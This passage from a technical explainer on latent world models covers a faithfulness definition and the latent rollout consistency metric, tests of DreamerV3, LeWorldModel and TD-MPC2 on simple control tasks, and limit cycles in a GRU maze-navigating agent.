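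The gap shows that the actions now affect the model's predictions, but not that the model predicts their effects correctly. The first loss directly pushes the two rollouts apart, and the test didn't compare the zero-action rollout with what happens in the game when the player does nothing. The planning results are better evidence of accuracy. The same planner mined a stone block in 19 of 20 trials and built a pillar in 17 with ActSWM, compared with 10 and 11 with LeWorldModel.

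### Comparing rollouts with the environment

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) defines a latent model as faithful to its environment if it meets two conditions once it has seen enough observations. First, predicting the next latent state must give the same result as taking the action in the environment and encoding what follows. Second, equal latent states must always correspond to the same environment state.

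A faithful model has no false resting states among the latents that real histories produce. If such a latent is a fixed point under some action, then by the first condition, taking that action in the environment leads to the same latent. By the second, the environment must then be in the same state as before, so it is also at rest under that action.

Some fixed points that fit this definition may be hard to learn. Reacher, one of the test environments, is a two-joint arm that stays still if it starts at rest and receives no control, so every position of the arm is a fixed point under the zero action. A world model that replaced this continuous set with a few fixed points joined by slow movement, like the memory rings described earlier, would predict that the arm drifts.

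To test the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compute latent rollout consistency:

LRC(H) = R²(encoded latent at step H, predicted latent at step H).

R² is the share of variation that the prediction explains, so a faithful model scores 100% at every horizon H. A high score alone does not show that a model is faithful, because latents are also easy to predict when the model maps everything to nearly the same one. Separate networks were therefore also trained to recover the physical state from the latent state.

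One study tested DreamerV3, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2 on Pendulum, CartPole and Reacher. TD-MPC2 is a latent model that learns from rewards without reconstructing images. The test set had 1,000 episodes of 100 steps with random, smoothly varying actions. None of the three models was faithful, although these control tasks are among the simplest in use. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their rollouts were inaccurate after a few steps.

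A further test showed how agents can succeed despite low LRC. TD-MPC2 normally chooses actions using learned estimates of reward and value and a learned policy. When the researchers removed these and planned with the latent dynamics alone, models with high LRC performed as well as before, but rewards dropped sharply for the image-based Pendulum and CartPole models, whose LRC was near zero. So an agent's success at its task is poor evidence that an analysis of its latent dynamics will apply to the environment.

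LRC can rule out a model, but it can't show that a model is faithful under every action sequence, as the definition requires, because the score comes from one random source of actions. That source varies actions smoothly, so it seldom holds one action for a whole episode or alternates strictly between extremes, which are the cases where attractors can appear or vanish. Repeating the test with held and alternating actions would take little extra work.

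### Limit cycles when the agent chooses its own actions

Attractors regain their ordinary meaning when a fixed, deterministic policy chooses the actions. Li and Liu (2025) studied such a closed loop of agent and environment in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*. They trained a GRU agent to find goals in 10 × 10 mazes where it saw only the nearest 3 × 3 cells. It reached the goal 96% of the time across 10,000 new mazes. The network receives rewards for reaching goals and doesn't predict observations, so it is a world model only in a loose sense.

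Each time the agent reached the goal, the environment returned it to the start but left its hidden state unchanged. As the agent learned a maze, its position and hidden state often settled into a repeating cycle. Li and Liu also repeatedly fed the network fixed sequences of observations, and they report limit cycles with negative Lyapunov exponents. A Lyapunov exponent measures the average rate at which small differences grow, so if all the exponents are negative, nearby states converge to the cycle.

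The contraction was measured near one cycle under the agent's own choices, and it doesn't imply contraction elsewhere. Two copies of the network in different mazes can settle into different cycles, which is useful for remembering a route. The hidden states also formed rings when projected onto a few dimensions, with neighbouring points representing similar directions. The rings are only limited evidence of a spatial map, because any repeating trajectory traces a closed loop. Disturbing the parts of the hidden state most closely related to the agent's paths doubled the path length and halved the success rate, so the agent relies on those parts.

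Under a different policy, the same hidden state could receive a sequence of observations that never occurs in the cycle, and we could not tell from the negative exponents whether the state would return to the cycle.
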